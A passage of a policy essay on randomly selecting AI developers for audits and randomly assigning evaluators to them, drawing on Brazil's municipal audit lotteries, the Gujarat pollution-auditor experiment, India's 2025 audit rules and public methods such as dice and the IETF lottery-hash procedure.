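Exemptions do spread audits more evenly. With four of the ten developers sitting out, each of the other six has a 4 in 6 chance of being drawn, and the chance that a developer is missed by all of the first four draws falls from 13% to about 2%. An organiser who mainly wants every developer examined within two years might therefore accept giving audited developers a safe half-year. The exemption would not work in the grouped draw, however, because once A and B have been audited, only C remains to fill two slots.

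Brazil could exempt recently audited municipalities from its lotteries because its list was so long. According to Avis and colleagues, an audited municipality was excluded from the next 3 to 12 lotteries, depending on the rules at the time. The February 2020 draw that Prata describes exempted 160 municipalities and still had 5,357 left. A list of ten AI developers, by contrast, would shrink by 40% if four were exempt.

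A compromise is to lower the odds of recently audited developers without removing them. In each round, the organiser could draw one slot among the four developers audited last time, giving each a 25% chance, and three among the other six, giving each a 50% chance. At a detection chance of 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed eight times the gain for developers with 25% odds and four times the gain for those with 50% odds. A developer's chance of escaping the first four draws would be 7.5%.

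A Brazilian proposal, *Random audits as a method for tackling corruption*, would raise the odds to 100% per mayoral term, so that auditors visit every municipality at least once. Repeat visits need to remain possible, because a single guaranteed visit would have the same weakness as a fixed rotation.

Audits can also cover past conduct. Brazil's auditors examine several years of federal transfers, so they may still discover money that a mayor stole during an exempt period. Evaluators could likewise ask an AI developer for all records since their last visit, including training logs, internal test results and monitoring alerts. This is probably the easiest way to shorten the safe half-year, but it depends on the developer's own records.

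### What the audits changed in Brazil

The programme began with 26 municipalities, one in each state, and grew to 60 per lottery. The CGU drew them with the national lottery's equipment and invited the press, political parties and civil society groups to watch. Within days, a team of 10 to 15 auditors arrived in each municipality and spent a week or two checking accounts, inspecting building work and talking to residents. Headquarters assigned the auditors a random selection of projects, and they could not add others on their own authority. The CGU sent the reports to prosecutors, police and local legislators and published them online.

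Avis and colleagues report that by February 2015, 40 lotteries had led to 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. A municipality's odds of selection averaged 1.3% per lottery. Over a mayor's four-year term, the odds ranged from 8.6% in Minas Gerais, which has more than 850 municipalities, to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. The CGU drew separately in each state, and the difference came from how it divided places among the states, not from a judgment that mayors in Rio de Janeiro were more suspect.

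Ferraz and Finan used the 2004 municipal elections to find out whether voters cared about the audit results. They studied 373 municipalities with first-term mayors who could stand again. Because the order of the audits was random, mayors audited after the election could serve as a comparison group for those audited before it. On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to re-election, but the effect depended on what the auditors found. If they reported two corrupt violations, the mayor's chance of re-election fell by 7 percentage points, and with three violations it fell by almost 14. In places with a local radio station, a clean report raised the chance by 17 points.

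These estimates are fragile. The 7-point figure excludes 11 municipalities with more than five violations and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The effect per violation is about half as large and not significant when those municipalities are included. Still, the radio results suggest that publicity accounted for part of the effect, which matters for arrangements with no formal penalty, such as the White House accord.

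Voters can punish a mayor only if the report appears before they vote. In November 2026, four CGU audit directors and a deputy secretary gave up their posts in a dispute over delayed reports, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Diretores da CGU pedem exoneração em meio a críticas sobre demora* (2026). Under a new procedure, the head of the audit division and the minister must learn of a report's contents before publication, and staff say this slows reports down. The CGU denies withholding reports and attributes the delay to legal checks related to election-season rules.

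To test whether an audit changes later behaviour, Avis and colleagues compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that had already had one. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and police or court action was 20% more likely. Using a model, they attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences. However, legal action was rare to begin with, occurring in about 3% of the comparison municipalities, and J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* adds that the legal effect was largely confined to places with their own judicial district. News of the audits also spread, and where there was local AM radio, municipalities with an audited neighbour had 7.5% fewer corrupt acts.

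It is slightly odd that a past audit mattered, since both groups faced the same odds of another one. Avis and colleagues argue that the mayors did not know how many lotteries there would be, so they judged the risk partly from what had happened to them and their neighbours. A well-publicised timetable would leave AI developers with less to guess about. Because all the municipalities were subject to the lottery, the 8% measures the effect of having been audited, not how much corruption the lottery itself prevented.

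Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that the same audits did little to reduce corruption among bureaucrats, although Brazilian law allows severe penalties for them. The only short-run improvement was in management practices, and only in very corrupt municipalities. An AI audit regime could have the same problem if the penalty falls on the company and doesn't affect the people who cut corners on a model's safety tests.

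### Raising the odds from 5% to 25%

The best evidence on the odds themselves comes from an experiment that Zamboni and Litschig designed with the CGU and report in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018). In May 2009 the CGU publicly drew 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Their odds for the year were 25%, compared with about 5% for the remaining 5,400. Even if auditors never missed anything, a penalty would have to be 20 times the gain to deter at 5% odds, but only four times the gain at 25%.

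The researchers then looked at three kinds of activity. In public purchasing, the higher odds reduced the share of audited money involved in corruption by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 18%. The share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 points, from 32%. Most of the improvement came in purchases where officials could restrict who was allowed to bid. Because the study compared only 30 high-odds municipalities with at most 90 others, the true fall in the share of money involved in corruption could plausibly be from 4 to 17 points.

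Health services did not improve. About half of the households surveyed said that community health workers visited less often than the required once a month, and the higher odds did not change this. They also did not affect fraud in a cash-transfer programme for poor families, but there was little fraud to deter, since neighbours and local officials can easily see how many children a family has.

Zamboni and Litschig attribute the contrast to differences in evidence and penalties. Purchasing officials must document every step, so an audit produces evidence that stands up in court, and the penalties include prison. A complaint about a closed clinic is one person's word against another's, and the staff can at worst lose their jobs. Raising the odds of an audit fivefold had no measurable effect where detection was doubtful and penalties were mild.

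AI audits would probably follow the same pattern, deterring best where the developer must keep records, for example of whether it ran a promised test before releasing a model. They should deter least where evaluators rely on what managers say about the company's attitude to safety.

The 120 municipalities in the experiment were exempt from the regular lotteries during the year, so no auditors were going to arrive before May 2010. Purchasing still became cleaner, presumably because auditors who came later would examine that year's files. The researchers could not rule out that corrupt officials waited until the year was over or stole from funds that the CGU does not audit. A developer under closer scrutiny could similarly postpone a risky project or move it to an affiliate that is not on the list.

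### Whether auditors favoured allies

A developer that bribes its auditor has almost no chance of being caught, whatever its odds of being drawn. Ferraz and Finan checked for this kind of corruption in Brazil by testing whether politically connected mayors received cleaner reports before the 2004 election, when a clean report was worth most to them. Mayors allied with the state governor had 0.155 fewer violations than expected, but the standard error was 0.256, so the difference could easily be chance. Ferraz and Finan found no sign of favouritism towards any of the six major parties. Mayors who had won narrowly in 2000, and so had the most to fear from a bad report, did not receive cleaner reports either.

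The test is reassuring but not very sensitive. The average municipality had between one and two violations, and the data don't rule out that auditors removed about 0.65 violations, on average, for allies. The test also compares audits before and after the election, so it would miss auditors who favoured allies throughout. Ferraz and Finan add that the auditors are well paid, win their jobs in competitive examinations and work in supervised teams. CGU officials told them that nobody had ever offered an auditor a bribe, but this is weak evidence because officials might say so even if it were untrue.

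The draw itself appears to have been random. In Ferraz and Finan's 2005 draft of *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, audited and unaudited municipalities differed significantly on 3 of 90 characteristics. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce four or five such differences on average.

Sérgio Seabra, a CGU auditor who co-wrote the Blavatnik School of Government's *How auditing can be directed against corruption*, thinks the public draws also helped protect auditors from political pressure by assuring outsiders that the selection was fair. He credits much of the deterrence to the frequent, deliberately dramatic draws, but says joint operations with the police gave the audits their "teeth".

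### From lots to risk scores

The CGU later added an alternative to the lottery. Its *Portaria nº 2.008, de 7 de agosto de 2015* (2015) replaced the 2003 rules and allowed the head of the CGU's audit division to choose, for each cycle, between a public draw and a "vulnerability matrix". The matrix scores places on published indicators, including economic development, federal money received and transparency. A local report, *Ribeirão das Neves entra em programa de fiscalização de repasses de recursos*, gives the number of indicators as 12.

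The same report gives the new quotas for draws, which grouped municipalities much as the AI example groups developers. Each cycle would include four of the 26 state capitals, ten other municipalities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, seven with 50,000 to 100,000, and 24 smaller ones. Each capital would have odds of about 15%. The smaller municipalities number in the thousands, so their odds would be well below 1%.

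The new rules also gave officials more influence before and after the draw. The CGU's regional offices could divide each state into sectors along its main travel routes, and in the 2016 draw only municipalities in sectors 1 and 2 were eligible. Saving travel time is a sensible reason for this, but municipalities in other sectors had no chance of being drawn, even if the seed was chosen honestly. By 2020, according to Prata, the CGU decided what to examine in each municipality after the draw, based on the sums involved and how critical the spending was. This discretion makes it possible for an auditor to send a team to the wrong files.

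Since then the CGU has leaned further towards risk. Its *Orientação SFC 4 2023* tells staff to set priorities for their yearly audit plans by risk. In a case study for the agency, Nascimento proposes ranking the municipalities of the state of Sergipe with an index of 33 indicators, because there is far more to audit than resources allow. Brazilian auditors still use draws, though. In January 2026 the state audit court of Goiás chose ten municipalities by lot, two from each of five regions, to check how they had spent money allocated by state legislators (O Popular, *Após sorteio, TCE vai fiscalizar aplicação de emendas em 10 municípios*).

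The Gujarat experiment suggests that the CGU has good reason to use what it knows about risk. But if it published a risk ranking, the municipalities at the bottom would know they won't be audited, and if it kept the ranking secret, officials could again spare their friends. An AI regime can avoid both problems by using risk scores to set the odds and a lottery to choose the developers. A developer with a bad score would move into a group with higher odds. One with a good score would still face odds high enough, given the chance of detection and the penalty, that it should expect to lose by cheating.

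## Assigning evaluators to developers at random

High odds of an audit will not deter a developer that can choose a lenient evaluator. Developers pick their own evaluators under today's voluntary arrangements, and under the FRONTIER Act they would still pick them, but from a list of licensed evaluators. A second draw could remove this choice by assigning evaluators to the selected developers at random. The best evidence on whether that works comes from pollution auditors in India.

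### How hiring makes evaluators lenient

An evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to go easy on its client, even if nobody offers a bribe. Companies can stop hiring strict evaluators, so the lenient ones get the work.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gathers studies of this problem from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. Stations with more services to sell to a customer were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

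Government licences do not necessarily help. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-certified rating agencies to grade packages of loans. Scholl recalls in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give the top grade lost market share immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

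Fees matter less to some AI evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission for access, and a team that writes a harsh report may not be invited back. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points to other ties. Many people qualified to evaluate AI used to work for a developer and may hold shares that they cannot yet sell. Others may hope for a job at the company they are examining. Assigning evaluators by lot would stop a developer from rewarding leniency with another audit, but it would not remove these personal ties.

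### The remedies on offer

Some proposals let developers keep hiring their evaluators and rely on licensing and competition to keep them honest. Under these proposals, the government would set safety outcomes, license private organisations to verify them, and withdraw the licence of any that fail. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than any agency and can update their standards faster. Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five such organisations, whose certification would help a company in court.

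This approach is weak because it relies on the government to notice when a verifier is too lenient. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, a careless verifier could keep its licence for years because nothing has gone wrong yet. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and that a competitive market fits voluntary verification better.

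Koivula and Tlaie would instead have AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would have to stop working on a company after a set period. This would break the financial tie between evaluator and developer, but a developer could still bribe whoever at the fund assigns the evaluators.

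LawAI's own answer is mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money, so it has a reason to want an honest assessment. But *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies and lack the data on past losses that they need to set prices. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large for the private market. This might make insurance available, but it would also spare insurers the losses that are supposed to make them careful.

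A government could also evaluate developers itself. Under ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), federal examiners would test the models and inspect the safety practices of every covered developer from the start. Private verifiers might supplement them later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Developers would not hire their own evaluators, although a corrupt official could still assign them a friendly examiner.

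Unlike all of these, assignment by lot lets nobody choose the evaluator. It also combines easily with them. A fund could pay evaluators assigned by lot, and a government could draw lots among its own examiners.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the experiment hired private firms to do these audits. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200, less than the required measurements cost, so some auditors were evidently inventing their readings.

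Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. (The same group ran the experiment with extra inspections in Gujarat at the same time.) They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, put a randomly chosen 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

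- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it. Audit firms with more certified teams received more plants.
- **A flat fee from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, whatever they reported. Plants under the old system said they paid 24,000 rupees on average.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the 20% figure but not which readings it would cover.
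- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks, half of the total, earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

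The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them by lot than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

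The plants responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The fall was mostly in water pollution (0.30 standard deviations), and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants, which makes the effect on air seem more certain than it was. The estimated fall in average pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

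The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to penalties. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

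In both groups, around 30% of the plants submitted no audit report in a given year, some because they disputed that they had to. The new system did not significantly change this. Similarly, assigning evaluators by lot would not stop an AI developer from refusing to let them in.

### Four changes at once

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so nobody knows how much random assignment contributed. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few plants to test each part separately.

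They have some weaker evidence on two of the other parts. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also seem to have reported more accurately at plants under the old system. There is no such estimate for random assignment.

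The case for including random assignment is therefore mostly theoretical. If plants still choose their auditors, back-checks are a weak incentive because a reputation for leniency continues to bring in work. Without checks, auditors can return a higher fee to the plant as a discount or a side payment. Random assignment also fails by itself if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring anything. This reasoning seems right to me, but an AI regime that adopted only the draw would be relying on the theory and not on the experiment.

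The experiment helps answer an objection from Scholl, who argues that random assignment destroys the competition that is supposed to make licensed verifiers improve their methods. Gujarat's auditors could not compete for clients under the new system, but in the second year they competed for bonuses based on their accuracy relative to one another. An AI regime could do something similar, for instance by giving more slots to evaluators that find faults others miss. However, accuracy is harder to measure in AI evaluations. A second team can measure the same chimney again, but two competent teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer.

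The test also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if, for example, the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### From the experiment to national rules

Gujarat adopted random assignment in its 2015 guidelines. According to J-PAL, the state's software now matches auditors to plants automatically, so neither auditors nor officials have any discretion, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's account, last updated in 2022, gives no figures for false reports or pollution since the change. The reform shows that a government can run random assignment across a whole state, but there seems to be no published evidence that audits stayed honest after the researchers left.

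India then introduced random assignment nationally, in a much vaguer form. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules on August 29, 2025, partly to make up for a shortage of inspectors. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts in state pollution boards were vacant. Rule 13 requires "a random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects. It does not specify who runs the draw, how they generate the random numbers, or whether anyone else can check the result.

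Other clauses seem to let the audited party choose. Rule 3 lists, among an auditor's duties, audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project. Rule 12 requires auditors to sign a declaration before accepting a task from either the company or the government. The draw may cover only audits ordered by the government, with companies free to hire whom they like to check their own compliance. Mongabay India describes both routes, but the rules don't state this distinction. If regulators accept reports from auditors that companies hired, those companies have little reason to submit to the draw.

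The rules also omit most of the Gujarat package. Rule 14 leaves the amount and method of payment to later guidelines, so companies may still pay their auditors directly. The rules require neither back-checks nor pay for accuracy. Under Rule 16, when an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's report prevails if the official's side gives written reasons and a senior civil servant approves. A company with a friend in the ministry could therefore draw an honest auditor and still have the auditor's report overruled.

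*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique published by Law and Other Things, adds that nobody has to publish the audit reports. The critique interprets Rule 13 as requiring random selection, but it also raises the concern that privately commissioned auditors will favour their clients, and suggests random allocation as one remedy. If its two authors, both lawyers in training, cannot tell whether the draw already covers those audits, companies will probably be able to argue that it does not.

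There is little practice to judge so far because no auditors have registered to be assigned. In January 2026 India's government changed its permit guidelines to let registered private auditors visit plants and verify compliance, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape*. On March 18 it put the National Productivity Council in charge of certifying and registering auditors for five years. The council has since said on its website that application forms for auditors will be "available soon". In its *Corrigendum*, the council asked everyone to disregard draft certification guidelines that had gone online by mistake.

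The chosen agency may also lack independence. Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms* notes that the council belongs to the government department that promotes industry, and that the commerce minister is the council's president. Debadityo Sinha of the think tank Vidhi told Mongabay India that the agency risks giving in to industry or government pressure unless it is independent.

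### Which teams can audit which developers

Random assignment was relatively easy in Gujarat because the auditors were nearly interchangeable. About 90% of the plants were textile factories, and every auditor measured the same pollutants by the same methods. AI evaluators differ much more, and there are far fewer of them.

Some audits need particular skills. SecureBio's biologists could not easily replace Goodfire's specialists in the internal workings of models. Audits involving a developer's classified government work may also need staff with security clearances. Teams should not audit a developer if they own shares in it or have close relatives working there. India's Rule 12 excludes auditors for similar reasons, including any who would be checking their own earlier work.

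Each of these exclusions can be reasonable, but together they leave fewer teams in the draw. Suppose developer A is among the four drawn for an audit, and one of the five available teams is friendly to A and will overlook any fault. A has a 1 in 5 chance of getting the friendly team if all five are eligible, but a 1 in 2 chance if exclusions remove three of the others.

The table shows how this affects deterrence. It assumes that A has a 40% chance of being drawn, an honest team has a 50% chance of finding the fault, and any team can audit the other three developers.

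| Teams eligible to audit A, including the friendly one | Chance that A gets the friendly team | Penalty needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | more than 6.25 times the gain |
| 4 | 25% | more than 6.7 times the gain |
| 3 | 33% | more than 7.5 times the gain |
| 2 | 50% | more than 10 times the gain |
| 1 | 100% | no penalty is enough |

With five honest teams, a penalty of more than five times the gain would be enough for deterrence. One friendly team combined with three exclusions can therefore weaken deterrence as much as halving the number of audits.

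The number of independent organisations matters as well as the number of teams. If one evaluator supplies two of the five teams and its managers are on good terms with A, A has a 2 in 5 chance of getting a friendly team before any exclusions.

### Keeping one team from working at rivals

Developers have good reason to object to evaluators who have just seen a competitor's training methods. METR currently works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies tolerate some overlap in who evaluates them. A random draw would make that overlap harder to manage because neither company could choose evaluators it trusted to keep its secrets.

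A strict ban on working at rival developers quickly reduces the number of eligible teams. Suppose teams 1, 2 and 3 audited the very large developers A, B and C, respectively, in the last round, and each team is now barred from the other two developers. Teams 4 and 5 can audit any developer. If the next round covers A, B, C and one smaller developer that any team can audit, there are 26 ways to give each developer a different team. A gets team 1 again in 14 of them, which is a 54% chance if all 26 are equally likely.

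Adding a rule against repeat visits to prevent this familiarity makes the assignment impossible. Only teams 4 and 5 could then audit A, B or C, which leaves one of the three without an evaluator. With so few teams, an organiser has to choose between the two rules or relax both. Barring individuals instead of whole organisations would help, as would letting the bar expire after a few months, when the secrets have lost some of their value.

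Evaluators who return to the same company learn how it works, which is why Raji and colleagues find the evidence on compulsory rotation mixed. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need time to learn a client's books, it may be better to assign them for longer than a year. But longer assignments also prolong the effect of an unlucky draw. With five eligible teams, A has a 1 in 625 chance of getting its friendly team in four consecutive audits if each has a fresh draw, and a 1 in 5 chance if a single draw settles all four. For AI, using a new lead team each time, with good handover notes from the previous one, might keep much of the knowledge without the long commitment.

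### Running the draw without leaving gaps

An organiser who assigns teams one developer at a time can end up with no eligible team for a later developer. If only teams 1 and 2 may audit developer A, and the organiser leaves A until last, there is a 30% chance that both teams have already gone to other developers. Somebody must then decide which assignment to undo, and a corrupt official could use that decision to help a friend.

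Drawing the whole assignment at once is safer. The organiser lists every assignment that respects the exclusions, numbers them, and draws one number. With four developers and five teams, the list has at most 120 lines. If only teams 1 and 2 are eligible for developer A and the other developers accept any team, the list has 48 lines, and A gets each of its two teams in 24 of them.

The list also reveals a less obvious way to cheat. Suppose team 1 is friendly to A, and an official rules that only team 2 has the skills to audit B. Team 2 must then go to B in every valid combination, so A is certain to get team 1. Someone who checked only A's own exclusions, which haven't changed, would still believe that A had an even chance of getting an honest team. Publishing the odds for every pairing of team and developer before the draw would reveal the problem.

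Developers can also get evaluators excluded on purpose. If past consulting work disqualifies an evaluator, A could offer small contracts to the three strictest teams and raise its chance of drawing the friendly team from 20% to 50%. An organiser could prevent this by requiring evaluators on the list to turn down such work. A right to veto teams would let developers exclude them for less money. OpenAI already approves individual team members in many cases. If developers insist on a veto, allowing each of them one would be tolerable with five teams, since it raises the chance of drawing the friendly team only to 25%.

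Evaluators may also want to refuse assignments, particularly to a developer known for giving poor access. They should have to declare these refusals before the draw, along with their conflicts of interest. The organiser can then publish a grid of all ten developers and all five teams, with a reason for each exclusion, before anyone knows which developers will be audited. If a developer has fewer than three eligible teams, the organiser should borrow a team from abroad or from a government institute before the draw, because if only two teams are eligible and one is friendly to the developer, the developer has an even chance of getting a lenient audit.

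## Producing a random number that nobody can steer

An organiser can publish the list of developers, their odds and the eligible evaluators well before a draw. The seed, the random number that determines the result, must be generated after these are published. It must be unpredictable until the draw, safe from influence by anyone with a stake in the result, and checkable later.

Many ordinary ways of getting a random number fail one of these requirements. If the seed is the time on the organiser's clock when they press a button, they can wait for a second that spares a friend. If the seed comes from a program on the organiser's computer, outsiders can't tell whether the organiser ran it once or kept rerunning it to get a preferred result.

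### Balls in a bowl

Drawing balls or capsules from a bowl is easy to watch and seems hard to predict. But criminals have fixed televised lotteries, for instance by weighting the balls, and a draw can fail to be random even when everyone is honest.

On December 1, 1969, US officials drew 366 capsules, each containing a date, on live television to decide the order in which to draft young men for the Vietnam War. Men born on the first date drawn got number 1, and the army called the lowest numbers first. With good mixing, every month should have averaged around 183.5. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2020) reports an average of 201.2 for January and 121.5 for December, so men born late in the year were more likely to have to serve.

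*Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) describes how officials had loaded the capsules. They put January's into a wooden box, used a cardboard divider to push February's in with them, and did the same for each later month. This mixed January's capsules with the others 11 times and December's only once. A colonel shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs. Just before the draw, officials poured the capsules into a bowl two feet deep without stirring them, and the people drawing took most of the capsules from the top.

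The draft lottery of 1940 had gone wrong in a similar way. Officials poured 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in lots of about 100, roughly in order, and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought was too short. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. At the end, six numbers had not come up, so officials held a "little lottery" for them.

If a draw is badly mixed, someone who knows the loading order can predict part of the result without touching the bowl. An AI draw could probably avoid poor mixing, because ten balls are much easier to mix than 366 capsules.

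The statistician John Tukey worked out how to repair the draft lottery. According to Johnson and colleagues, he argued that people can judge randomness only by knowing the process, not from a single result, and that combining several devices is safest. If two people each toss a coin and go by whether the coins match, the outcome is fair as long as one coin is fair, even if the other is a two-headed penny.

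The 1970 draw followed much of his advice. The National Bureau of Standards supplied 25 random orderings of the dates and 25 of the numbers, each in an envelope, and someone picked one envelope from each set. Officials loaded the date and number capsules into separate cylinders in those orders, then turned the cylinders for an hour before the draw.

### Dice, and the step from a number to a developer

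Arel Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill proposed using ten-sided dice to choose which ballots officials recount by hand after an election. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, describes a simplified version in which each die supplies one digit, and the die's marking or colour shows which digit it supplies. After Pennsylvania's 2022 election for governor, state officials instead rolled 20 dice to produce one long seed, which they entered into software that chose the batches of ballots to audit, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice*.

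The organiser can choose one of the seven smaller developers, D to J, by rolling three ten-sided dice to get a number from 000 to 999. The organiser divides the number by seven and adds one to the remainder to get a place on the list. For example, 613 leaves a remainder of 4, so H, in fifth place, gets the audit. To fill a second slot, the organiser removes H from the list, rolls again and divides by six. A roll of 249 leaves a remainder of 3, which selects G, in fourth place.

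The organiser has to discard any roll from 994 to 999 and roll again, because 1,000 is 142 sevens plus six. Otherwise D to I would have 143 winning numbers each and J only 142. This bias is tiny, but it grows quickly if the range of numbers is smaller. With a single ten-sided die, D, E and F would each win on two digits and have a 20% chance, while the other four would each win on one digit and have a 10% chance.

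The same method can pick from a numbered list of evaluator assignments. If the list has 120 lines, the organiser discards rolls of 960 to 999, divides any other roll by 120 and uses the remainder to pick the line.

Calandrino and colleagues object that dice are easy to tamper with. A dishonest official could swap in a loaded die or dab glue on one side. If a die never shows less than five, the recount will never reach a precinct whose number contains only digits below five, so a cheat can safely alter the votes there.

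The effect of a loaded die on an AI draw depends on how many developers are on the list. With ten developers, the last digit alone decides who is chosen, so a cheat needs to control only one die. With seven, all three digits affect the remainder, and the draw stays almost even as long as any two of the dice are fair. An organiser with ten developers could get the same protection by having several people roll for each digit and adding up their rolls.

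Dice also give an official an excuse to roll again, such as a die landing at an angle or falling off the table, so the rules should specify in advance how to handle these cases. Cordero found that some election officials were wary of dice because people associate them with gambling, although others embraced them.

### Lottery results and other public events

An organiser can take the random number from a future event that somebody else runs, instead of generating it. Brazil's CGU did this by basing its seed on national lottery results. The best-documented example comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Each year it draws ten volunteers by lot to serve as voting members of the committee that nominates its leaders.

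*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), also known as RFC 3797, sets out a procedure for selecting volunteers at random. The organiser publishes a numbered list of volunteers and settles disputes about it by a deadline. They also announce which future events will supply the seed and exactly how to turn the results into names. After the events, anyone can do the calculation and has about a week to object.

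The calculation uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. *Mechanism Design and Blockchains* (Mamageishvili and Schlegel, 2020) lists the properties it should have: the same text always gives the same code, a small change to the text gives a code that looks unrelated, and it is infeasible to work back from the code to the text or to find two texts with the same code.

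IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows a complete draw, with 168 volunteers and the results of four lotteries: New Zealand's Lotto, the US Powerball, EuroMillions and one from Western Australia. It worked as follows:

1. The organiser put each lottery's numbers in ascending order and joined them into one line of text. Sorting matters because lotteries sometimes report their numbers in the order drawn, and a different order would give a different hash.
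2. They added a counter to the text, hashed it, and treated the code as one enormous number.
3. They divided this number by 168. The remainder was 20, so the volunteer in place 21 was the first choice.
4. They removed that name, increased the counter by one, hashed again and divided by 167, continuing in this way until they had enough names.

The organiser had to draw 13 names to fill the ten seats, because at most two members may come from the same organisation and five of the first 11 people drawn worked for Huawei. The organiser did not need to discard any numbers, because the codes are so large that the bias from leftover values is negligible.

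Hashing also evens out the odds when some results of an event are more likely than others, as in a horse race. *Separate Random Number Generation from Correlated Sources* (Yang, 2014) proposes a similar lottery for allocating scarce resources, which uses public data and evens out the odds with a mathematical step other than hashing.

Public events can be ambiguous sources of randomness. Mamageishvili and Schlegel give the example of using tomorrow's rain. People would have to agree on where to measure it and how much counts, and someone could bribe whoever takes the measurement. Eastlake warns against using share prices and trading volumes because trading can be suspended, companies can merge and rounding can change.

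The IETF's draws have had such problems. The 2014 draw relied partly on the US national debt figure for July 3, which did not appear until late on July 7 (IETF, *NOMCOM 2014-15*, 2014). The organisers had also announced a EuroMillions draw for "Friday July 5", when Friday was July 4. They decided that the meaning was clear, and it probably was. But a corrupt organiser could plant an error like this and later choose the reading that suited them.

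The period for contesting the list should end before any of the lotteries is drawn. Otherwise, people who know the early results could push for changes to the list that would help them. In 2025 the IETF changed its dates after feedback so that every lottery took place after this period (IETF, *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2025). The 2026 draw had less margin. The original timetable set June 23 for naming the lotteries and July 8 for finalising the list (IETF, 2026). The organiser sent out an updated set of lotteries on July 8, the same day as the Powerball draw it included (IETF, *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2026).

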